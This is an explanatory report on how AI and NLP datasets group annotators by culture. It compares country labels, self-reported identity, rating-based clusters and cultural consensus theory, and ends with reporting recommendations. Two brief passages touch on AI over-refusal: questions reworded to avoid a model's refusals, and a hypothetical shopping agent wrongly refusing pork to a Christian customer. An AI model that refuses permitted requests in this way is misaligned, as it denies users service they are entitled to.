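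With both nationality and value scores, a researcher can investigate why annotators from two countries label comments differently. If the gap shrinks once the analysis includes value scores, values probably account for part of it. If the gap remains, the cause may be language, knowledge or recruitment, or the questionnaire may have measured values too poorly for the analysis to remove their effect.

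A questionnaire would give the Nigerian-born woman from the earlier example one set of scores, which may predict some of her judgements better than any of her country labels. But the scores would not show whether she understands current Nigerian slang or which country's laws apply to what she reads online.

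## Can groups be drawn from people's own identities or answers?

Many AI researchers who study culture group people by country. They could instead ask people which groups they belong to, or group people who give similar answers. Both approaches respond to an objection that anthropologists and linguists raised against national categories long before AI researchers adopted them.

### Identity without a map

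Gupta and Ferguson (1992) argue in *Beyond "Culture"* that social scientists tend to picture the world as a school map, on which each country is a separate block of colour with its own society and culture. They call the belief that citizens and territories naturally belong together the "national habit". This belief fails most obviously for people who live on borders or keep crossing them. They ask, for example, what "the culture" is of farm workers who spend half the year in Mexico and half in the United States. They add that words such as "multiculturalism" and "subculture" do not solve the problem, because people can use them to describe variety within a nation without asking why culture should be divided by nation.

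Gupta and Ferguson are equally critical of tying each tribe or people to its own territory, so a dataset that replaces "Nigeria" with "Hausa", "Igbo" and "Yoruba" could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. They want researchers to ask how colonial rule, trade and migration made a group distinct, rather than assume that it always was. They also observe that ideas of distinct homelands can become more important to people as places become more mixed. A nation may therefore matter a great deal to someone's identity even if it describes their way of life poorly, which is a reason to ask people about their identity instead of inferring it from an address.

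Zhou and colleagues reach a similar position through sociolinguistics, the study of language in social life. Early sociolinguists compared speakers by class or gender. Later ones looked for categories that mattered locally, and many now treat identity as something people build while they interact. Zhou and colleagues cite an exchange between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at, and the other replies in English that her Spanish "ain't all that". The first girl was using Spanish to claim a Mexican identity and the second was disputing that claim, though both might well have given the same answer to a question about ethnicity.

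Based on this theory, Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for cultural categories in their data instead of imposing them in advance. They could also choose categories to suit the product. For a health chatbot, grouping users by medical knowledge may be more useful than grouping them by nationality, because a developer can adjust how much the chatbot explains. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend asking local and transnational communities which categories matter to them.

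If identity shifts from one conversation to the next, as the theory holds, any label stored once per person will sometimes be wrong, including one the person chose. This makes the theory more useful for criticising labels than for choosing between them. Researchers still need some way to group annotators, so they have to compare what the available labels capture and what their drawbacks are.

### Asking people who they are

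A questionnaire can record identity in several formats, and each loses different information.

| Format | What it captures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list, one answer | Categories that are easy to count and to compare with a census | People who fit several categories, or none, have to choose one or tick "Other" |
| Closed list, several answers | Mixed and overlapping identities | Many small combinations |
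| Free text | The person's own description | Someone has to sort the answers into categories later |
| Strength of identification | How much a group matters to the person | Extra questions, with the usual problems of rating scales |

In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a short closed list of identities left a small "Other" group whose members had nothing in common except that no other category on the list fit them. The annotators, mostly born in the United States or Britain, were 73.6% White, 8.3% Asian, 7.8% Black, 6.0% Mixed and 4.1% Other. They made 223 contributions in total, so "Other" had at most nine people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of nine people has a standard error of a third of a point, almost as large as the 0.4-point gap in the two-country example.

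Some identity categories also mean different things in different countries. In everyday British English, "Asian" usually refers to people with roots in South Asia, while Americans more often use it for people with roots in East Asia. A researcher who pools British and American annotators under that label may combine two groups whose members would not consider themselves one group.

Letting people tick several boxes respects mixed identities, but five boxes allow 31 combinations, and analysts seldom keep them all. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) prepared four datasets on harmful language for analysis. They merged combinations of race to keep the number of categories manageable, and removed annotators who had given more than one religion or sexuality. These decisions are ordinary in statistics, but they leave each remaining annotator in a single category for each trait,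 even though the questionnaire allowed several answers.

If people describe their identity in free text, somebody still has to assign them to groups later. The woman in the earlier example, who was born in Nigeria and now lives in Canada, could describe herself as "Nigerian by birth, South African by schooling". This would be more accurate than any checkbox, but she would be in a group of one until somebody coded her answer. If a form allows only one nationality, she has to choose the category herself. Gupta told the Stanford University News Service that the children of immigrants "feel the pressure to choose a national identity".

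Asking people how strongly they identify with a group separates those who fit the label from those whose lives it shapes. A Catholic who attends Mass every week and one who last went as a child would tick the same box on a survey. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan considered commitment as well as tradition in their study of coreligionists. Annotation datasets rarely include a question about how strongly people identify with a group.

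Detailed answers about identity can also reveal who gave them. A form with two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups, six religions and four levels of education has 1,200 possible combinations, so many people in a panel of 200 would have a combination that no one else shared. *GENDIS* had only nine annotators and reported their backgrounds by country team. Eight completed the voluntary questionnaire, and the researchers described the ninth person's background from what they already knew, even though that person had not filled it in.

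Revealing their identity is dangerous for some respondents. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, killers used the ethnic label on identity cards to pick out Tutsi, and the government later removed the label. People in countries that punish homosexuality or leaving a religion have good reason to lie on a form or skip the question, so the data will be least accurate where the minority is most at risk. A country label is much cruder, but revealing where they live endangers few annotators.

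### Identity and country as predictors

These drawbacks might be acceptable if identity predicted people's labels much better than country does. Few studies record both, but *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) does. It modelled whether annotators labelled tweets as sexist. Compared with White annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of applying the label, and Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds. Annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in the comparison region.

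If the two effects multiply, and a White annotator in the comparison region has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator in that region would have an 85% chance and a Black annotator from Africa only 25%. Neither "Black" nor "Africa" would be an adequate label alone. But effects this large often come from small groups, and if most of the African annotators were Black, the model would have had little evidence to separate ethnicity from region. The characteristics of the tweet mattered more than ethnicity or region. Ethnicity and region also seem to overlap in DIVE, where cultural zone added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender.

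Maurer and colleagues found even less support for grouping people by identity in two of their four datasets. One covers hate speech and records annotators' race, religion, sexuality, gender, education and income. The other covers offensiveness and records their ethnicity, gender, age, politics, occupation and education. The method pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero and keeps those whose 90% interval still excludes zero. In both datasets, it kept no effect of an annotator characteristic by itself. Most of the effects it kept came from features of the text, such as slurs and negative words. In the offensiveness data, two characteristics mattered in combination with the text. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'.

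The method is designed to discard weak effects, so this result does not rule out an effect of identity. It does help explain why earlier work on the same offensiveness data reported demographic differences. The 262 annotators gave about 50 ratings each, and an analysis that treats those ratings as coming from 50 different people overstates its precision. If 22% of the variance lies between annotators, as in D3CODE, the standard error for a difference between groups is less than a third of what it should be. Maurer and colleagues avoided this by giving each annotator a separate baseline. These two datasets did not record country, and D3CODE, another of the four, records country of residence but not ethnicity or religion, so none of the three can show which label is better.

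### Groups found in the ratings

Finding categories in the data, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, requires no identity questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a simple version, which calculates how often each pair of annotators gave the same label and then uses an algorithm to cluster those who agree. Each group can then have its own label for an item, in place of one majority vote. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) first trains a model to predict every annotator's labels without demographic information. It then clusters annotators by the patterns the model has learned, and only then checks whether people in a cluster share a background.

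Clustering always produces groups, even when the answers are random. Suppose that people answer three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and a researcher separates those with at least two yeses from the rest. Two members of the same group will match on 62.5% of their answers on average, and members of different groups on 37.5%. On a fourth question, also answered by tossing a coin, both figures would be 50%. Researchers therefore need to test the groups they find on answers they did not use to form them.

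In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested groups drawn from people's own ratings. A language model read some of a person's ratings and briefly described the values behind them, and another model learned to predict ratings from such descriptions. To form groups, the researchers took 100 descriptions and searched for the two, four or eight that predicted ratings best when each person was matched to the description that suited their earlier ratings. They then matched new people to these descriptions in the same way and predicted the rest of their ratings.

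These groups predicted better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Two groups preserved 60% of the useful information in people's past ratings for toxicity, and 51% for American political opinions. Eight groups did about as well as individual descriptions of each person. The results were weaker for hate speech and moral judgements. Demographic information added little in most datasets. The exception was the opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted answers well.

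The comparison favours groups found in ratings, because the method uses ratings each new person has already given, which demographic labels don't require. The finding is still useful to a company with a record of its annotators' past work.

It is also doubtful whether such a group is a culture. A cluster might contain raters from 20 countries who share only a habit of rating strictly, like some of the moral clusters in D3CODE. Zhou and colleagues hold that identity comes from people relating to one another, but members of a cluster may not know it exists. Before calling the cluster a culture, a researcher would at least want evidence that its members share a set of beliefs.

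### Cultural consensus theory, step by step

Anthropologists can test this with cultural consensus theory (CCT), which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) introduced in *Culture as Consensus*. The method is for fieldworkers who do not know the locally accepted answers to their own questions or which people know them best. It estimates both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. It assumes that one set of accepted answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are about equally difficult.

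The data are a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. Let *D* be a respondent's cultural competence, the probability that they know the accepted answer. A respondent who does not know it guesses among the *L* options. Respondents *i* and *j* then give the same answer with probability

*D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*) ÷ *L*

If *M* is the share of questions on which they actually matched, rearranging gives their agreement corrected for guessing:

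*D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>* = (*LM* − 1) ÷ (*L* − 1)

For yes-or-no questions, the corrected agreement between two respondents is 2*M* − 1, where *M* is the share of answers on which they match. Romney and colleagues tried the method on students who took a 40-question true-or-false general knowledge quiz. Two of the students matched on 34 answers, or 85%, so their corrected agreement was 0.70. That figure is the product of the two students' competences, but many pairs of numbers multiply to 0.70, so it isn't enough to work out either student's competence. With three or more respondents, there are enough pairs to work out everyone's.

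The corrected agreements form a second table, with a row and a column for each respondent. The table's first eigenvector, once scaled, gives each respondent a competence estimate. These are the estimates whose pairwise products come closest to reproducing the whole table. In an analysis of four students, the two who matched on 34 answers had estimates of 0.90 and 0.76, whose product is 0.68. Among all 41 students who took the quiz, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with their marks, although the method had not used the correct answers.

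The last step estimates the accepted answers by giving competent respondents more weight. Among the four students, the best one counted for almost exactly as much as the other three together. When that student gave one answer and the rest gave the other, the method gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct, whereas a majority vote would have picked the answer the three shared. The four students' answers were enough to recover 37 of the 40 correct answers.

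Few respondents are needed when competence is high. According to Romney and colleagues, nine people with an average competence of 0.7 can settle 95% of yes-or-no questions at 99% confidence, compared with 23 people if the average is 0.5. This gives some support to benchmarks that ask five people per country about widely shared knowledge. But the calculation holds only if there is one set of accepted answers, and an accepted answer can be false. Most of the 41 students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton had starred in *Spartacus*, and the consensus answer was also wrong.

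Researchers check for a single shared culture by comparing eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each successive pattern accounts for. By convention, the first should be at least three times the second. Romney and colleagues also require every score in the first eigenvector to be positive. In the quiz, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

They then applied the test to people in a Guatemalan town who had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and every score was positive. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. Keeping only the 12 people with positive scores still did not produce a consensus. The townspeople thus shared a culture of contagion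 but not one of hot and cold remedies, a difference their country label would not show.

### A small table with two camps

Suppose that six people say whether four habits are rude.

| Respondents | Shoes indoors | Whistling indoors | Refusing food | Arriving late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Rude | Not rude | Rude | Not rude |
| E and F | Rude | Not rude | Not rude | Rude |

People in the same camp match on every question, so their corrected agreement is 1. People in different camps match on half the questions, which is no better than guessing, so their corrected agreement is 0. The first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 4, with scores of 0.5 each for A, B, C and D and 0 for E and F. The second has an eigenvalue of 2, with nonzero scores only for E and F. The ratio of the two eigenvalues is 2, so the test fails. A researcher who ignored the failure would report the answers of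 A, B, C and D as the consensus and conclude that E and F know nothing about their culture.

The test can also pass when it should not. If two camps agree with each other only as often as guessing would produce, the ratio is the size of the larger camp divided by the size of the smaller. The test will therefore miss a minority that makes up less than a quarter of the respondents, and members of that minority will look incompetent rather than different.

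The choice of questions also affects the result. Two equally large camps that give opposite answers to a quarter of the questions and agree on the rest have a ratio of exactly 3, so adding questions on which everyone agrees can change the result from two cultures to one.

If E and F instead disagreed with the others on all four habits, their corrected agreement with the others would be −1. One pattern would then account for the entire table, with an eigenvalue of 6, and the other eigenvalues would be zero. The ratio would be as high as it can be, and only the minus signs on E's and F's scores would show that there are two groups.

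The threshold of 3 is a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios for eight datasets, four of them between 2.6 and 2.9, and finds that the consensus model performed well on those four too. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose a different way to judge whether the model fits.

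### Consensus among people and among models

Pothugunta and Lalor extended the method to language models. They chose ten countries by ethnic fractionalization, the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups. In the five countries they called single-culture, it ranged from 1% in Japan to 17% in Germany, with Armenia, Greece and the Netherlands in between. In the five they called multicultural, it ranged from 49% in the United States to 66% in Peru, with Mexico, Malaysia and Colombia in between.

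For each country, the researchers took World Values Survey answers in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. They then asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, how someone from that country would answer. They used six wordings with each model, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They analysed people and models separately, then compared them in two ways. First, they measured the share of questions on which the people's and the models' consensus answers matched after rounding. Second, they took the share of variance that the first eigenvector explained among the models and subtracted the same share among people. A positive difference means that the models agreed with one another more than people did.

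| Domain | Matching answers, multicultural | Matching answers, single-culture | Extra consensus among models, multicultural | Extra consensus among models, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.031 | −0.305 |

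The models showed more consensus than people in 18 of the 24 combinations of domain and type of country. On corruption, their answers mostly matched the human consensus but exaggerated how widely people share it. On science and technology, their answers agreed with one another but often differed from people's. Comparing average answers could detect the error about science but not the exaggeration about corruption.

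On happiness and well-being, the models agreed with one another less than people did, especially in the single-culture countries. After Pothugunta and Lalor corrected for testing 12 domains, this was the only one in which the extra consensus differed significantly between the two types of country (*q* = .036). The share of matching answers did not differ significantly in any domain.

Even that one difference may have little to do with culture. The questions listed for this domain ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. These are facts about individual households, so a cultural group has no accepted answer for its members to know. Where hardly anyone goes hungry, nearly everyone says "never", and the method counts this as strong consensus. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are in the single-culture group and much richer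 than Peru or Colombia, so the result could reflect prosperity.

Pothugunta and Lalor also changed the method in ways that make it harder to judge whether people share a culture. They measure agreement by the correlation between two people's answers, which ignores how high or low each person's answers are overall. Someone who thinks few officials and no journalists are corrupt can count as agreeing perfectly with someone who thinks all officials and most journalists are. The corruption domain has only five questions, so these correlations can contain at most four independent patterns, and the strongest explains at least 25% of the variance even if everyone answers at random.

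More seriously, they drop the minus signs when calculating competence and report the share of variance explained rather than the ratio of eigenvalues, so two camps with opposite views would look like one group of highly competent people. Their results compare the strength of the main pattern among people and models, but do not show that any of the ten countries has a single culture.

Agreement among simulated people needs particular caution because their answers are not independent. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a model played four people from each of 20 countries and answered 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 country panels passed the consensus test, with a median eigenvalue ratio of about 23, far above the ratio for the American students or for the Guatemalans on contagion. Since one model played all four people in each panel, the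 ratio may show only that the model was consistent with itself.

Pothugunta and Lalor used country as the unit. They labelled Malaysia multicultural because of its ethnic mix, then estimated one consensus for all Malaysians. The same method could test whether Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians share one set of accepted answers on religion and one on corruption, or whether some other division fits better. Researchers would not have to choose the groups in advance, because *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory that allows several sets of accepted answers in one population.

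## When is a country label good enough, and what should a dataset report?

Grouping people by their answers requires many answers per person, which most datasets don't have. Most datasets do include a country label, which is sometimes good enough, depending on the claim researchers want to make with it.

### Matching the label to the claim

The Egyptian state decides the country's public holidays, so a company can look them up in one official calendar, but Egypt's more than a hundred million people may disagree about which comments are offensive.

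| Use | Claim | Evidence needed | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the right currency, holidays or emergency number | This fact or rule applies in the country | An official source or a few informed residents | Country where the person is using the product |
| Compare countries' average values | Residents of A and B differ on average | Large representative samples and comparable questions | Country of residence |
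| Test everyday knowledge | This answer is common in the country | Informants from several regions, with a count for each answer | Country, region and language |
| Set one moderation rule per country | The rule suits the platform's users there | Reactions from a cross-section of those users, including groups that comments target | Country of use, plus group membership if users volunteer it |
| Say what a nation finds offensive | Most people in the country share this judgement | Many ratings per comment from a cross-section of the population | Country, plus age, religion, region and schooling |
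| Say whose values a model resembles | The model is closer to one population than to another | Full distributions of answers, several prompt wordings, results for subgroups | Country and subgroup |
| Adapt answers to one user | This person holds this view | The person's own statements or past choices | No group label; ask the person |

Even for laws and institutions, the right country depends on the question. The Nigerian-born woman who now lives in Canada needs Canada's emergency number, but her Nigerian and British passports determine which visas she needs. Some laws also vary within a country. Egypt applies different rules on marriage and divorce to Muslims and Christians, so a legal chatbot told only that a user is in Egypt may give the wrong answer.

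National averages are stable with a thousand random respondents per country, but not with five annotators. Inferring one user's views from their location is even less reliable, because a person's country is a weak predictor of their views and the user may be travelling abroad.

Moderation rules are a harder case because a company may have to set one per country even though people there disagree. *D3CODE* warns against using its results to define platform policies. Even if one group calls more content offensive than another, moderation should not necessarily differ for that group.

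### Localization

Zhou and colleagues would treat much of the work on culture in language technology as localization, which means adapting a product to a particular market. They think researchers are far from building systems that understand culture in general, but many practical goals don't require that understanding. For example, a shopping agent has to avoid food that breaks a customer's religious dietary laws, and a recipe app might suggest substitutes for an ingredient.

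Under this proposal, a developer specifies what the application is for, which audiences it will serve, and how far it should adapt to them. The purpose limits the knowledge the application needs. A recipe app can adapt freely, but a health service might do better to assume nothing about a patient's background. Zhou and colleagues note that a website offering "Spanish" rarely lets users choose a regional variety. They accept such design choices as practical but want developers to make them openly.

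Localizing currencies and calendars by country avoids the validity problem. A developer who claims only that an app shows Egyptian pounds to customers in Egypt is not making a claim about culture, and anyone can check whether the app does this.

A developer localizing an offensive-comment filter for Egypt still has to know what people there find offensive, but the 225 panel members only have to represent the filter's users there. If the filter is for an English-language forum, those users, like the panel members, read English and spend time online. The panel may therefore resemble them better than a representative sample of Egyptian adults would. Its ratings can be fairly good evidence about the forum's Egyptian users even though they are weak evidence about Egyptians in general.

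Localization also gives the developer outcomes to check after launch, such as how often users in Egypt appeal a removal or report a comment the filter missed. Psychologists call agreement with such an outcome criterion validity, and it is easier to test than construct validity because nobody has to define Egyptian culture first. But the developer still has to decide whose complaints matter. If a comment insults Coptic Christians and most users let it pass, a low overall complaint rate will make the filter look well adapted. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with equality for marginalized groups in that society.

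For attitudes, localization replaces a question about culture with a narrower one that a company has some chance of answering. It helps less with a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer cannot list in advance what people will ask. It also does not make country the right boundary. The shopping agent needs to know the customer's own dietary rules. If it used a default based on Egypt's Muslim majority, it would wrongly refuse pork to a Christian who wanted it.

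### What existing guidelines recommend

Readers can judge any of these claims only if they know who supplied the labels, and papers often leave this out. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing. The papers gave some information about recruitment for 90% of the tasks and the number of items for 86%, but annotators' language proficiency for only 24%. These rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in their title or abstract. In 72 tasks that people coded by hand, papers reported annotators' nation of origin too rarely to give a stable estimate of how well the coders agreed about it.

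Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report nation of residence and nation of origin, along with traits such as age, gender and political orientation. They also caution that this recommendation should not lead researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) has a longer list of 25 questions for dataset builders, ranging from the wording of the task to the upkeep of the dataset after release. The questions cover which communities a model trained on the data might affect, whether the annotators include members of those communities, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether annotators can withdraw their data later. None of the questions is about which kind of country label a dataset contains.

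Díaz and colleagues give a good reason to record more than country. They cite a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. People with ties to the community labelled the images differently from social work students trained for the task. Both groups would presumably have had the same country label, "United States."

AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend changes that go beyond filling in a form. They want researchers to involve social scientists from the start of a project, let annotators explain their answers in words, and record where a community disagrees instead of publishing one correct answer. They also suggest comparing how people use a concept such as freedom or kinship in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. This would reveal more about a culture than a five-point scale can. But they do not say how many people a researcher should ask, and a few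 thoughtful explanations can be as unrepresentative as a few ratings.

For tests of models, Nguyen and Ahmad recommend showing the uncertainty around a model's position on the map of values, choosing the system prompts in advance, and reporting results for at least one alternative. They also recommend reporting their noise-to-signal ratio for each question and excluding questions with a ratio above 1.

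In Nguyen and Ahmad's own data, excluding noisy questions would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. The removed questions would often differ between models, so two models' positions would no longer rest on the same questions. It would also remove the abortion question for six of the 11 models with a valid ratio, although Nguyen and Ahmad count that question among those that best distinguish cultures. Keeping every question and reporting its noise beside it would avoid these problems.

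Their experience also shows why a paper should report the exact wording of its questions. They first asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid one model's refusals, and this was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the survey's own wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

Adding requirements may not change much by itself. The main computational linguistics conferences introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. Reporting was already improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards, though we can't know what would have happened without the checklist. Reviewers are probably more likely to enforce a short list than another long one.

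### A short list and a rewritten claim

Six details would let a reader judge most claims that rest on a country label. The table gives them for the Egyptian ratings.

| What to report | The Egyptian case |
|---|---|
| Which country label | Country of residence |
| Recruitment and exclusions | Online survey panel; strong self-reported English; no one who failed a quality check |
| People per group and ratings per item | 225 people; fewer than two ratings per comment on average |
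| Spread within the group | A chart of each country's answers; a standard deviation of 1.48 for the whole Arab Culture region |
| Between-country share | 2.9%, with another 0.7% between regions |
| Individual ratings | Released, which made later reanalysis possible |

A dataset should report how many participants were excluded from each country, because exclusions can alter a comparison between countries. Davani and colleagues mixed five harmless sentences, such as "Ditto to everything said here", into the comments each participant rated, and removed anyone who rated even one of the five as at all offensive. This check removes careless participants, but it may also remove careful ones who seldom use the bottom of a scale. If that habit is more common in some countries, the check removes more people there and lowers those countries' average ratings.

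If a team can provide only one of the last three items, it should release the individual ratings. With these and the country labels, other researchers can calculate the spread and the between-country share and try other groupings. They can't recover individual ratings from a majority vote.

With these details, a researcher can correct the claim from the start of this report that a comment "is offensive in Egyptian culture". The data support this sentence instead:

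In an online survey panel, 225 members who lived in Egypt and reported strong English gave a set of deliberately difficult English comments an average offence rating above 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The study recruited by residence, so the new sentence refers to people who lived in Egypt, some of whom may not be Egyptian. It leaves out culture because the ratings cannot isolate it, and it leaves out the single comment because that comment had too few ratings from Egypt. A researcher who wants to discuss the comment can report how many people in Egypt rated it and how many of them called it offensive. An abstract has no room for all of this, but it can say "panel members in Egypt" instead of "Egyptian culture".

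### Privacy, money and the number of countries

Most of the list takes little extra work, since researchers already have the information. But releasing individual ratings can reveal who gave them. Davani and colleagues recruited 57 people in Qatar, only three of them in the oldest age group. Someone who knew that an older colleague had taken part could narrow the search to three sets of answers, some of them about comments on religion or homosexuality. A team can reduce this risk by giving each annotator a random identifier, publishing only the country with the ratings, and sharing age and gender only with researchers who agree to protect that information. Díaz and colleagues advise telling annotators before they start how the team will store and publish their data.

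Measuring disagreement within countries takes more ratings per item, which costs money. The D3CODE task took a median of 13 minutes, so 4,309 people spent roughly 930 hours producing about 151,000 ratings, not counting the quality checks. The same number of ratings could have supported other designs.

| Design | Countries | Comments | Ratings per comment in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 21 | 4,554 | 1.6 on average |
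| Fewer comments | 21 | 239 | 30 |
| Fewer comments and countries | 7 | 718 | 30 |
| One country | 1 | 4,554 | 33 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average rating from 30 random people in a country has a 95% margin of error of about half a point. That is too imprecise to detect most differences between countries on a single comment, but precise enough to distinguish a comment that most people in the country tolerate from one that most find very offensive.

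Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering many cultures and covering each in detail. The table shows that researchers can also use fewer items. A team could keep all 21 countries and measure disagreement within each by using 239 comments instead of 4,554. It would then have fewer examples for training a filter and would lose some rare topics.

A mixed design would reduce this loss. Half the ratings could go to a core of about 120 comments, each with 30 ratings per country, to measure how much people within each country disagree. The other half could go to the remaining 4,434 comments, with about 17 ratings each from all countries combined, to keep the range of topics wide.

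Some projects instead spend their budget on examining each response in detail. *JuICE* covers only four countries, with 44 annotators, but two native speakers read each of its 1,050 chatbot responses closely and explained what seemed wrong. Their explanations identify errors that a multiple-choice benchmark would miss. For example, a character in a story set in Bangladesh visits a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. About 47% of the errors people found required this kind of cultural or social interpretation, compared with 24% of the errors GPT-5.1 found.

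Close reading by two people does not show how widely others in the country share their view. *JuICE* also kept an error only if every human validator accepted it, which makes the remaining errors more trustworthy but removes the disputed ones. Publishing the disputed errors separately would show where native speakers disagree, without further annotation.
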